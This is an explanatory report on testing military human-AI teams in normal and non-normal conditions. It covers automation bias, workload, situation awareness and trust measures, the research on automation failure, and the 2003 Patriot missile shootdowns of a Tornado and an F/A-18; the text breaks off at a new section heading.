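# Human factors evaluation of military human-AI teams in normal and non-normal operations

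## What is being evaluated, and what counts as normal and non-normal

Human factors evaluation of military human-AI teams tests service members and AI systems together, on the work they will share, to find out how well they perform as a team. A human-AI team, which military documents often call a "human-machine team", is one or more people and one or more AI systems that depend on each other to do a task. For example, an intelligence analyst and a program that marks vehicles in satellite pictures are a team, and so are a pilot and an uncrewed aircraft flying alongside. Human factors is the study of how people perceive, decide and act when they work with technology, and the design of technology to suit them. Evaluators want to know how the team performs in normal operations, when the AI, crew and equipment work as expected in the conditions the designers had in mind, and in non-normal operations,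 when any of this is not the case.

### Why a test of the model is not a test of the crew

Engineers can test the vehicle-marking program alone by running it on thousands of pictures whose contents they already know and counting its mistakes. Even if it finds 95% of the vehicles, a commander still does not know how many the analyst and the program will find together, because the test does not measure how the analyst uses the program. An analyst who searches every picture before looking at the program's marks may catch most of the missing 5%, but one who has come to assume that unmarked pictures are empty will catch none of it. That habit is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output, or lack of output, instead of checking the evidence oneself.

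Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, observe that defence testing has concentrated on the performance and reliability of the technical system and not on how it and its operators work together. A civilian case illustrates what this can miss. The National Academies report *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes a deep-learning system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. The system was about as accurate as human specialists under controlled conditions but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand, for reasons that researchers discovered only by going there.

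In *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation*, a 2021 briefing from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research organisation that works for the Pentagon, Wojton, Vickers and colleagues go further and argue that nobody can predict a team's performance from what is known about each member individually. Their example is a team in which a drone looks for survivors in a collapsed building, a ground robot pulls them out and a human medic treats them. The drone chooses where to search, so it in effect decides whom the medic sees first. Separate tests of the drone, the robot and the medic would miss this effect. The drone example doesn't need experimental support, but the broader argument draws on earlier research on teams, not on an experiment by Wojton and colleagues.

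Researchers disagree about whether a machine can be part of a team. Wojton and colleagues call a machine a teammate only if it pursues the same goal as the human, affects the situation and coordinates its actions with others. They consider a machine that only carries out assigned functions a tool, and say existing tests handle tools well. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman rejects the team metaphor altogether because it leads users to expect too much. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, a chapter of the 2022 report, keeps the word because people and AI can be interdependent without having equal authority or responsibility. The distinction matters less for testing than the dispute suggests, because an analyst can rely too heavily on the vehicle-marking program even though it is a tool by the strict definition. This report therefore uses a loose definition of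 a team that requires only dependence.

The person's role matters more. People work with AI in four main roles: deciding for themselves with the AI's advice, approving or refusing actions the AI proposes, supervising while the AI acts, and taking over to do the job by hand. Thomas Sheridan and Gunnar Johannsen described supervision in 1976 as monitoring "to determine whether operations are normal and proceeding as desired", and stepping in if not. One operator can fill all four roles in a single shift, and each needs different skills. Deciding with advice takes judgement about the case, supervising takes sustained attention, and taking over takes manual skills that the operator may have had little chance to practise while the AI did the job. The National Academies committee expects a human-AI team to outperform people or AI alone only if the people can predict what the AI will do, trust it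 to the right degree, decide accurately with its input and control it in time.

Two official activities are supposed to address these concerns. One is human systems integration (HSI), the procurement discipline that brings human concerns into the design of a system. The Department of War's *Human Systems Integration* page (the US Department of Defense has used that name since 2025) lists seven domains: human factors engineering, how many people a system needs, what kind of people they must be, what training they get, their health and safety at work, their living conditions, and their protection from attack. Covering all seven lets HSI practitioners compare different kinds of remedy. If three operators cannot cope when the AI fails, for example, practitioners can weigh a better display against a longer course or a fourth operator.

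Test and evaluation (T&E) means gathering and judging evidence about a system. Developmental testing informs designers while they can still change the system. Operational testing checks whether typical military users can do the mission with it in the field, under realistic combat conditions. AI makes both kinds of testing harder. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) acknowledges that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, because outputs are unpredictable, small changes of input can alter them, some models are opaque, and behaviour depends in complex ways on the training data. Testers therefore cannot safely generalise from the cases they tried to the cases they did not. Updates add to the difficulty. The National Academies committee thought that developmental testing followed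 by operational testing was reasonable for software that behaves the same way every time, but unsustainable for AI whose code keeps changing. It asked for user testing before each update, especially when the update changes what the user sees.

### Where "non-normal" comes from

"Non-normal" is a term from airliner flight manuals. The guidance attached to *CS 25.1581 General*, a specification from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, sorts the procedures in a manual into three classes. A normal procedure applies to systems "functioning in their usual manner". An "abnormal or non-normal" procedure requires the crew to act after a system or component fails, to keep the aircraft airworthy enough to fly on and land. An emergency procedure requires immediate action to protect the aircraft and its occupants from serious harm. The US Code of Federal Regulations has the same three classes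 in *§ 25.1585 Operating procedures* (2014). *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017), guidance from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, uses the terms more loosely, listing "normal, abnormal, non-normal, and emergency" together as things airline procedures should cover. Writers on AI also use "off-nominal" and "off-normal".

The aviation meaning of "non-normal" is too narrow for AI. It ties the term to something that has broken, but an AI can give a wrong answer even when every part is working. It also describes procedures, which exist only for problems that somebody foresaw.

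Civilian evidence from NASA suggests that crews handle emergencies and abnormal situations much better when training and checklists have anticipated them. *The Challenge of Aviation Emergency and Abnormal Situations* (Burian, Barshi and Dismukes, 2005) draws on a review of 107 reports to a US aviation incident system. Twenty-two described "textbook" situations, generally a single malfunction that crews practise often in the simulator and for which a good checklist exists. Crews handled 19 of those well (86%), compared with 6 of the other 85 (7%). Some of that gap comes from the way the researchers sorted the reports, since a good checklist helped to make a case "textbook" and a poor one could count as bad handling. People also chose which incidents to report. But sorting alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The finding matters for failure injection, the practice of deliberately introducing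 an AI error or other fault into a test to observe how the crew responds. A test that injects only faults the crew has rehearsed will overstate how well the crew handles faults in general.

### Five kinds of non-normal condition

For AI, then, "non-normal" has to cover more than breakdowns. It is convenient to sort the conditions by where the trouble starts.

- The AI is wrong. The sensors work, the situation is one the designers planned for, and the output is false anyway. The National Academies committee's civilian example is a Tesla car that took the moon for a stoplight.
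- The AI or its data are lost or degraded. Jamming cuts a link, or a faulty sensor feeds in bad numbers. On a Boeing 757 in 1996, as Burian and colleagues relate, a blocked air-pressure tube gave the autopilot a false airspeed. The autopilot responded by commanding a steep nose-up attitude, and the crew had to make sense of contradictory indications of flying too fast and of stalling.
- The environment lies outside the operating envelope, the range of conditions within which the system should perform as specified. An image recogniser trained on old pictures of one region may go looking for targets in another. In 2022 the National Academies committee found that the Pentagon had no system for checking periodically whether AI had drifted in this way, or for telling operators how well it suited the problem in front of them.
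- An enemy deceives the system. Researchers have fooled face recognition with a pair of glasses, and a little tape on a road sign got a Tesla to drive at 85 miles an hour instead of 35. Those are civilian demonstrations. A military opponent has more reason to try, and somebody on the crew has to watch for it on top of the ordinary job.
- The crew is tired, short-handed or in the middle of a handover. Here the AI may be working perfectly. Under stress, Burian and colleagues explain, attention narrows and working memory holds less. One airline crew with a pressurisation problem at night struggled to read its checklists and realised afterwards that it should have turned the cockpit lights on sooner.

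The sorting predicts what the crew will notice. A dead link is usually obvious, but a false output looks like a true one, as does the output of an AI that an enemy has deceived. The crew can find these errors only by checking another source. Recovery means noticing that something is wrong, working out what, and restoring acceptable performance in the time available. A test that cuts the link and times the response measures the end of that process but not the noticing, which may be the hardest part. When the fault occurs in the test also matters, because people respond worse to the first failure of a system they have found reliable than to later failures (the first-failure effect).

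Serious non-normal events are rare in airline flying, but war makes several of the five conditions common. Opponents jam, spoof and hide; campaigns move to places that the training data never covered; and crews work long shifts and lose people. These conditions also occur together. If an enemy jams at three in the morning, a tired crew has to work with missing data, and testing fatigue and data loss separately does not show how a crew handles both.

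### What testers measure

Testers first measure task performance, which includes how many targets the crew identified correctly, how many it missed, and how many of its decisions were right. These results mean little without an unaided baseline, the performance of the same people on the same task without the AI. The National Academies committee notes that people with an AI aid may do worse than people without one, citing research from as early as 1994. Testers also record response time, from when a problem appears to when the crew acts. When the AI had been doing the work and a person has to take over, this is usually called out-of-the-loop recovery time.

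Wojton and colleagues warn that mission outcomes can hide a team's vulnerabilities, because a human or a machine may perform badly in a mission that still succeeds. Testers therefore measure the people as well as the outcomes.

Workload is the mental demand that a task places on a person, relative to the person's capacity. The standard instrument is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire in which operators rate six things after a task: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they did. Testers average the ratings, sometimes weighting them by how much each operator says they mattered. The index is cheap and widely used, but because operators complete it afterward, their ratings can miss a minute of very high workload in a quiet hour unless the tester asks about that minute.

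Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. Asking operators to rate their own awareness is of little use, because people do not know what they have missed. The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) instead tests them on questions with known answers. The tester freezes the simulation at a moment the operators cannot predict, blanks the screens and asks, for example, where the nearest hostile aircraft is, which of their own aircraft is short of fuel and which track will reach the ship first. The score is the share of correct answers. The method requires a simulator that can be paused, and it interrupts the work, so it cannot be used in most live exercises.

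Trust is the least standardized of the measures. In *Developing AI Trust*, Razin and Alexander (2024) report more than 60 proposed measures of trust in AI and autonomous systems, and more than a hundred definitions of trust in technology. They separate trust, a state of mind in the user, from trustworthiness, a property of the system that varies with the mission and the setting. The aim of a test is to see whether the user's trust matches the system's trustworthiness, so more trust is not in itself an improvement.

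Questionnaires measure trust, which is a state of mind. Reliance is what the operator does, and testers can observe it directly by recording how the operator responds each time the AI is right and each time it is wrong. Reliance is calibrated when the operator accepts correct recommendations and rejects incorrect ones, so testers need the acceptance rate for each. An operator who accepts 95 of 100 correct recommendations but also 90 of 100 incorrect ones is agreeing with the AI without checking it, and a trust questionnaire could not reveal this.

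Measures of workload and situation awareness have decades of validation, but the newer measures of trust and teamwork do not. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) acknowledges that the department's models and measures for human-autonomy teaming are "not yet comprehensive or mature". When questionnaire answers conflict with observed behaviour, the behaviour is better evidence.

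### Why an average misleads

Suppose testers have good measurements of accuracy and put them all into one average. An invented example shows what can go wrong. Unaided crews make the right decision 85% of the time in all conditions. With the AI they are right 95% of the time in normal conditions and 50% of the time in non-normal ones, because they follow it into its mistakes. Let *p* be the share of cases that are non-normal. Average accuracy with the AI is then

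0.95(1 − *p*) + 0.50*p* = 0.95 − 0.45*p*

Crews with the AI outscore the unaided 85% as long as *p*, the share of non-normal cases, is below about 22% (0.10 / 0.45). In a trial where one case in ten is non-normal, crews with the AI score 90.5%. The programme office can truthfully report a gain of 5.5 percentage points, even though these crews get half of the non-normal cases wrong.

Errors also differ in what they cost. Give an error in normal conditions a cost of 1, and an error in non-normal conditions, where the mistake may be a shot at a friendly aircraft, a cost of 10. The expected cost per case is:

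Unaided: 0.15(1 − *p*) + 10 × 0.15*p* = 0.15 + 1.35*p*

With the AI: 0.05(1 − *p*) + 10 × 0.50*p* = 0.05 + 4.95*p*

The two are equal when 0.10 = 3.60*p*, so the break-even share falls to about 2.8%.

| Non-normal share of cases | Accuracy unaided | Accuracy with AI | Cost per 100 cases, unaided | Cost per 100 cases, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 85% | 94.1% | 17.7 | 14.9 |
| 10% | 85% | 90.5% | 28.5 | 54.5 |
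| 30% | 85% | 81.5% | 55.5 | 153.5 |

At 10%, the AI improves accuracy but nearly doubles the harm from errors. Statistical methods can't resolve that conflict. Someone has to decide how much worse one error is than another, which is more a commander's judgement than a tester's, and estimate *p*, which in war depends partly on the enemy.

The example unrealistically assumes that fog and fatigue don't affect unaided crews. If unaided crews were 60% accurate in non-normal conditions, the AI would lower accuracy by 10 points instead of 35. With non-normal errors still counted ten times as heavily, the break-even share would rise to about 9%. Testers therefore need to measure accuracy with and without the AI in both normal and non-normal conditions, and to run enough non-normal trials for precise estimates.

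The general formula for the break-even share is *p* = *g* / (*g* + *kl*), where *g* is the accuracy gained in normal conditions, *l* is the accuracy lost in non-normal ones, and *k* is how many times worse an error is in non-normal conditions than in normal ones. It also indicates where effort is most useful. With the original numbers, raising the accuracy of crews with the AI to 100% in normal operations increases the break-even share from 2.8% to 4.1%. Raising their accuracy in non-normal operations from 50% to 75% instead, through training or a better display, increases it to 9.1%.

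## Experiments on automation that works and then fails

Experiments in which people work with automation until it fails are the main scientific reason for testing human-AI teams in both normal and non-normal operations. Most were civilian, most used students, and nearly all tested automation that followed fixed rules. They suggest that automation can help people while it works and leave them worse off when it fails. Researchers disagree about how far this pattern holds for professionals doing realistic work.

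### Bainbridge's argument

Many of the later experiments tested an argument from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983). Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about industrial plants where computers ran normal operations and a human operator watched, ready to take over in abnormal ones. She argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which she called an arbitrary collection of tasks.

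Taking over from automation requires manual skill. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. The skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a computer may control the plant like a beginner. Operators also tend to take over when something is wrong with the process, which requires more skill than usual.

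The operator also needs to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant, but an operator who has to act quickly after an alarm does not have that time.

Monitoring is also hard. Vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. An alarm can take over the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. If a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, using more information, the operator cannot check them in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

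Bainbridge warned that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control, and recommended that automatic systems "fail obviously". Bainbridge also advised against artificially raising the computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. This is a reason to inject failures in tests and simulators rather than in live operations. Bainbridge also argued that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in operator training, because operators rarely have to step in.

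### What changes when automation fails

In 1995, Endsley and Kiris tested part of this argument. Participants made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from human expertise. Some participants kept more control over the decisions than others. The expert system then failed, and the participants had to decide without it. Endsley and Kiris measured situation awareness, workload and decision time.

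Participants who had worked with more automation were slower to decide after the failure, and low situation awareness was associated with slow decisions. Workload did not differ significantly. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive thinking. Someone who is given a route instead of choosing one does not have to weigh the alternatives, and so knows less when the advice stops. Intermediate levels of control seemed to preserve more awareness than full automation.

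Other experiments gave different results. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber found that more automation in a dynamic control task was associated with better situation awareness and higher workload, and made almost no difference to performance after a failure.

Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey therefore pooled 18 experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis. To compare automation in machines as different as autopilots and medical aids, they divided a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For example, a military program might filter satellite pictures, conclude that a convoy is moving, recommend a response and carry it out. One system had a higher degree of automation than another if it did more of the work at the same stage, extended to a later stage, or both.

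For each experiment, the team ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by result, treating results as tied unless they differed significantly. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well the two rankings agree. It is +1 if every increase in automation goes with an increase in the result, −1 if every increase goes with a decrease, and 0 if there is no consistent relation.

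| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | Effect of more automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 | Better |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 | Worse |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 | Lower, but with mixed results |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | Lower |

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the saying "the higher the trees are, the harder they fall". Of the four results, the benefit in routine work has the strongest statistical support (*p* < 0.001). The loss after a breakdown is less certain (*p* = 0.03), and the result for situation awareness is barely statistically significant.

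The pattern was strongest in six experiments comparing automation that only informs people with automation that also helps them choose an action. Tau rose to +0.68 for routine performance and fell to −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The 2014 team recommended that people keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions wherever it matters that they can take over. The team found no "medium" degree of automation that brought the benefits without the risk.

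The recommendation is plausible, but the −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown and both came from Manzey's group in Berlin. Ranks also discard the size of an effect, so a one-second delay and a crash can count the same. A programme office cannot use these results to predict how much worse its crews will perform when an AI fails.

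The pooled result for breakdowns is also of limited use for evaluating AI, because "performance after a breakdown" meant doing the task by hand after the automation had stopped completely. When participants followed wrong advice, or missed a problem that the automation had failed to report, the meta-analysis counted the error as a sign of poor situation awareness. Those are the errors to expect when an AI keeps running but gives false output, which is one of the most important failures to test.

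### The first failure

The first-failure effect arises because a crew that has seen a system give a hundred correct answers has reason to watch something else, and starts checking the answers only after one is wrong. A test with many failures can therefore underestimate the danger of the first.

As an invented example, suppose crews miss the first failure 60% of the time and each later failure 10% of the time. In a test with ten failures, the average miss rate is (0.60 + 9 × 0.10) / 10, or 15%. A crew in the field that sees one failure a year may have a miss rate much closer to 60%. Testers should therefore report results for the first failure separately, and schedule it after enough normal work that the crew has come to rely on the system. Even then, crews who know they are being tested may be more alert than usual.

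*Predicting Pilot Performance in Off-Nominal Conditions* (2009) pooled 35 studies of civilian pilots in realistic flight simulators and compared how often they failed to notice rare events, such as another aircraft on their runway. The differences were large and statistically significant depending on whether pilots had reason to expect the event, where it appeared, and whether they were using a highway-in-the-sky display, which draws the planned route as a path to fly along.

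Hooey, Wickens and colleagues (2009), in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, found that advanced cockpit displays as a group made pilots less likely to detect such events. The group included head-up displays, which project information into the pilot's forward view, and datalink, which sends text messages to the cockpit. The researchers attributed the result to complacency and to "cognitive tunneling", in which a display holds the pilot's attention and the pilot neglects everything else. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, connected missed events with change blindness, the failure to see an inconspicuous change outside the centre of vision.

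A display can have this effect even when it works as designed. For example, an AI that correctly marks vehicles on a screen could draw an analyst's eyes away from something it was not designed to mark. Tests should therefore include some unexpected events unrelated to the AI, and compare how often crews notice them with and without it.

Each crew can experience a first failure only once, so studying first failures takes many crews. Suppose eight crews each face a surprise failure and all eight notice it. If the true miss rate were 31%, the chance of this result would be (1 − 0.31)⁸, or about 5%, so the result cannot rule out a miss rate that high. If 30 crews all noticed the failure, the result would rule out miss rates above about 10%. A sample large enough to measure routine performance may therefore be much too small to measure the response to a surprise.

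### The dispute over realistic work

Students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study nuclear power plant operators, doubt that the results apply to trained professionals in complex settings. In a reply to another critic, they argue that simple and complex systems differ in kind, and that the behaviour of complex ones is essentially unpredictable.

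In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the lumberjack effect with data from a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. Eight crews of three licensed operators worked through procedures with software, and each crew used four versions of it, from manual to highly automated, in random order.

The crews began with a routine test of the plant's pressure relief system, opening and closing 16 valves over about half an hour. One valve failed, leaving a relief valve stuck open, and the software could not go on to the next step. The right response was to close a second valve in line with the stuck one. The stuck valve caused trouble again during a later disturbance and when the reactor shut down automatically. Four versions of the scenario used different valves and disturbances.

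More automation had no significant effect on response time, performance in handling the failure, or workload. Situation awareness increased, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying findings from simple tasks to complex work.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the valve had failed in the study, but the software that guided the crew had not given bad advice or shut down. Software that helps a crew manage a fault might well improve their response to a broken valve, but that would not show how they cope when the software itself is wrong. The study also did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between performance in routine work and performance during a failure.

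In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Jamieson and Skraaning use three aviation safety events to argue that this definition of failure is too narrow, because automation can also fail through something it depends on, such as a sensor that feeds it false data. The point is reasonable, especially for military systems, whose sensors an enemy may jam or deceive. But the two kinds of failure put different demands on a crew, and success with one is poor evidence of success with the other. A test of the vehicle-marking program from the previous section would need both good pictures that the program marks wrongly and corrupted pictures that cause it to make errors. Chiou's commentary on the article, *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), suggests that a classification of failures could help testers identify hazards.

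The measure of situation awareness is also open to doubt. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers compared their answers with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues object that an operator may know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Jamieson and Skraaning chose the questionnaire partly to avoid interrupting the crews, a reasonable aim in a realistic simulation, but asking afterwards cannot show what the operators understood when the valve first stuck. The statistical result is not very secure either, because Jamieson and Skraaning gave its *p* value as 0.05 in 2018 and as 0.01 in a later article.

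The operators reported more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation, which is consistent with the lumberjack effect. Wickens and colleagues think the study gave these reports too little weight. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that the operators may have disliked unfamiliar software. The crews' unchanged performance outweighs their reports only if the test was sensitive enough to detect a change.

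Wickens and colleagues doubted that eight crews were enough for that. In their reply, *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning added data from two more scenarios, which gave the analysis a 94% chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed. They still found no significant effect on response time (*p* = 0.78) or task performance (*p* = 0.70). The added data largely resolve the objection about sample size, but not the problem of surprise, because a crew that had already encountered a stuck valve had reason to expect another in the next scenario. Jamieson and Skraaning point out that many crews did not learn the solution and that performance continued to vary widely, but repeated scenarios still measure how crews handle a kind of problem they have seen before.

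The nuclear study is therefore good evidence that more automation does not always make professionals worse at handling problems, but weak evidence about how they respond the first time the automation misleads them.

### What this means for military testing

*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a presentation by Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), compared six experiments that used professionals, military personnel or realistic simulators. The table shows the effect of more automation in each experiment. "No difference" means no statistically significant difference.

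| Participants | Routine performance | Performance after a failure | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military personnel directing uncrewed aircraft | Worse | No difference | No difference |
| Active-duty personnel supervising several uncrewed aircraft | No difference | Not measured | No difference |
| Air traffic controllers | No difference | No difference | No difference |
| Airline pilots | Better | Not measured | Not measured |
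| Nuclear plant staff, mostly engineers, working alone | Better | No difference | No difference |
| Licensed nuclear crews (the disputed study) | Not measured | No difference | Better |

None of the four experiments that measured performance after a failure found the loss that the lumberjack effect predicts, but small samples make these results hard to interpret. The first military experiment had six participants, and the second had three for each level of automation. The 20 controllers in the air traffic experiment tended to do better by hand than with an unreliable aid, but the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.14). The difference could be due to chance, or it could be a real effect that the experiment was too small to establish.

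Some further evidence favours automation in complex work. Balfe reports in *Impact of Automation* that higher levels of automation reduced perceived workload in both normal and disrupted phases of a realistic control task. Performance varied least between participants at the highest level. However, the disruption, like the stuck valve, was a problem in the work, not an error by the automation.

The laboratory results give defence testers reason to test for a loss in performance when the AI fails, but they do not show whether a particular crew will suffer one or how large it would be. The realistic studies are not grounds for skipping the test, because they include few military participants and few surprise failures by the automation itself. Testing the actual crew and system, both with the AI working and with it failing, and comparing the results with an unaided baseline would supply the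 missing evidence.

Such a test should also avoid making failures random, a common weakness of laboratory work. Participants can then learn how often the automation fails but not when to expect it. Crews in the field can learn that a system performs poorly in fog or with a certain type of vehicle, and check it more carefully in those conditions. Random failures prevent them from using that knowledge and may make experienced crews look worse than they are. If failures instead follow the AI's known weaknesses, testers can see whether crews have learned them. A few failures should still fall outside any known pattern, since an enemy will look for weaknesses that the crew has not discovered.

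### Whether the pattern holds for AI

Most of these experiments used automation that behaved consistently. The National Academies committee notes that most work on requirements for military systems also assumes the system will behave consistently, but systems based on machine learning may not. The committee found little research or guidance on evaluating human-AI teams at the limits of what the AI can do.

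Endsley's *Ironies of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) extends Bainbridge's argument to AI. People compensate for a machine's weaknesses by learning what they are, but an AI that learns and changes is harder to understand. Its limits and biases may be hidden, and they can bias its users' decisions. Fluent language can make it even harder to judge whether to trust an answer. Endsley also argued that AI was not yet intelligent enough for many of its intended uses. AI has improved greatly since then, but greater reliability does not remove Bainbridge's problem, because users get less practice in noticing and correcting failures when an AI fails less often.

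Endsley's paper is an argument and does not measure the size of these effects. Direct evidence is beginning to appear, including a civilian experiment in which nurses did better with accurate AI predictions and worse with misleading ones. The experiment supports the concern about wrong advice, but it was a single session, so it cannot show what months of reliance do to a crew's skill or vigilance, or what happens after an update. If a new version corrects old errors and introduces new ones, a crew that has learned to check for the old ones may again face a first failure.

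## Patriot missile batteries in Iraq, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army crews operating Patriot air defence missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three airmen aboard. These shootdowns are the best documented failures of a military human-automation team, because British and American investigators examined them and an Army psychologist then spent years tracing the causes. The operators were soldiers at war, unlike the students in most laboratory experiments. Patriot's software followed fixed rules and did not learn, so its errors were easier to anticipate than those of a modern AI. Army testers had seen it make similar errors before the war.

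### How a battery identifies and fires

A typical Patriot battery has a radar, a control station, generators and several launchers, according to *Patriot*, a reference page from CSIS, a Washington research centre. In 2003, two soldiers ran engagements from the control station, which was a van. A battalion headquarters coordinated several batteries, but a battery could fire in self-defence on its own.

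The software shows each object that the radar follows as a "track" and classifies it, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile. Anti-radiation missiles home in on radar signals, so they threaten the battery. The classification depends on the object's flight path and other characteristics, including its response to an identification friend or foe (IFF) query. In an IFF query, the battery sends a coded radio signal, and equipment on a friendly aircraft replies automatically. A missing reply is ambiguous because the aircraft could be an enemy or a friendly aircraft whose equipment has failed.

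*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes how much work a Patriot crew could leave to the software.

| Task | With the operator deciding | Automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying a track | The operator weighs its location, speed, IFF reply and electronic emissions, and labels it friend, unknown or hostile | The software assigns the label |
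| Engaging a target | The software ranks the threats but fires only on the operator's order (semi-automatic mode) | The software fires unless the operator stops it |

John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the airspace is crowded and mistakes are more likely. The mode was also nearly all-or-nothing, and operators had few points at which they could influence an engagement.

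When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi ballistic missiles left too little time to direct each step, so crews switched to automatic. The Army came to rely on it afterwards, and Kahn and colleagues found that by 2002 official guidance made automatic engagement the default.

### The Tornado, 22 March

Shortly before midnight Greenwich time, a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait had just begun its descent when a Patriot missile hit it at about 18,000 feet. The pilot and navigator died instantly. The Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* (2003) identifies the pilot as Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main and the navigator as Flight Lieutenant David Williams.

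The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the system displayed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. An IFF query got no reply. The track now met all the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire in self-defence. The crew had about a minute to decide, and launched. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

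Three things that might have identified the aircraft were missing:

- A reply from the Tornado. Ground crew had checked its encrypted IFF, known as Mode 4, before the engines started, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The likeliest cause was a power failure that did not trigger a cockpit warning. Procedures existed for flying without IFF, but the airmen did not know they needed them.
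- The battery's codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. Nobody had loaded them. The inquiry thought this made the accident more likely, although a power failure on the Tornado might have silenced Mode 1 as well.
- A view of the wider airspace. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. With a fuller picture, the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed.

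The software's criteria were also too broad. They covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and a descending Tornado fitted them. The inquiry called for narrower criteria based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. It found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement, and US investigators found no negligence, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news report.

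Sources disagree about how much time the crew had. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives a figure of under ten seconds. The British inquiry's figure of a minute is probably better, because the inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries. The difference affects the remedy, because a crew with a minute can call a neighbouring battery or watch the track longer, but with ten seconds it can do little except accept or refuse what the screen shows.

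### The F/A-18, 2 April

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They had batteries put their launchers on standby while the software stayed in automatic mode, so a battery could fire only after someone returned a launcher to "ready".

Hawley relates that eleven days later, radar interference produced a track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director, the officer in charge of engagements at battalion headquarters, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready, without a separate decision by the crew. The director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or had forgotten.

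The missile's own seeker switched on as it neared the expected target. Instead of a ballistic missile, it detected an F/A-18 flown by Lieutenant Nathan White, 30, who was returning from a mission near Karbala. UPI (2003) reported that White's last email home had listed avoiding American Patriots among his main concerns.

Hawley's 2007 report and the Pentagon's advisers instead describe the error as a misclassification of the aircraft itself. The distinction matters for testing because a better IFF system might have saved the jet if the software misclassified it. But an IFF reply from the jet would probably not have removed a track that interference had created somewhere else. The later interference account is more detailed, but it is one expert's reconstruction, and some of the underlying investigations remain classified.

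An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director, reasoning that there was enough evidence after launch to abort the missile. Hawley considered this hindsight, and US Central Command decided against disciplinary action (Ricks, 2004, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*). The Air Force responded by barring the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

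### Thousands of friendly flights for each missile

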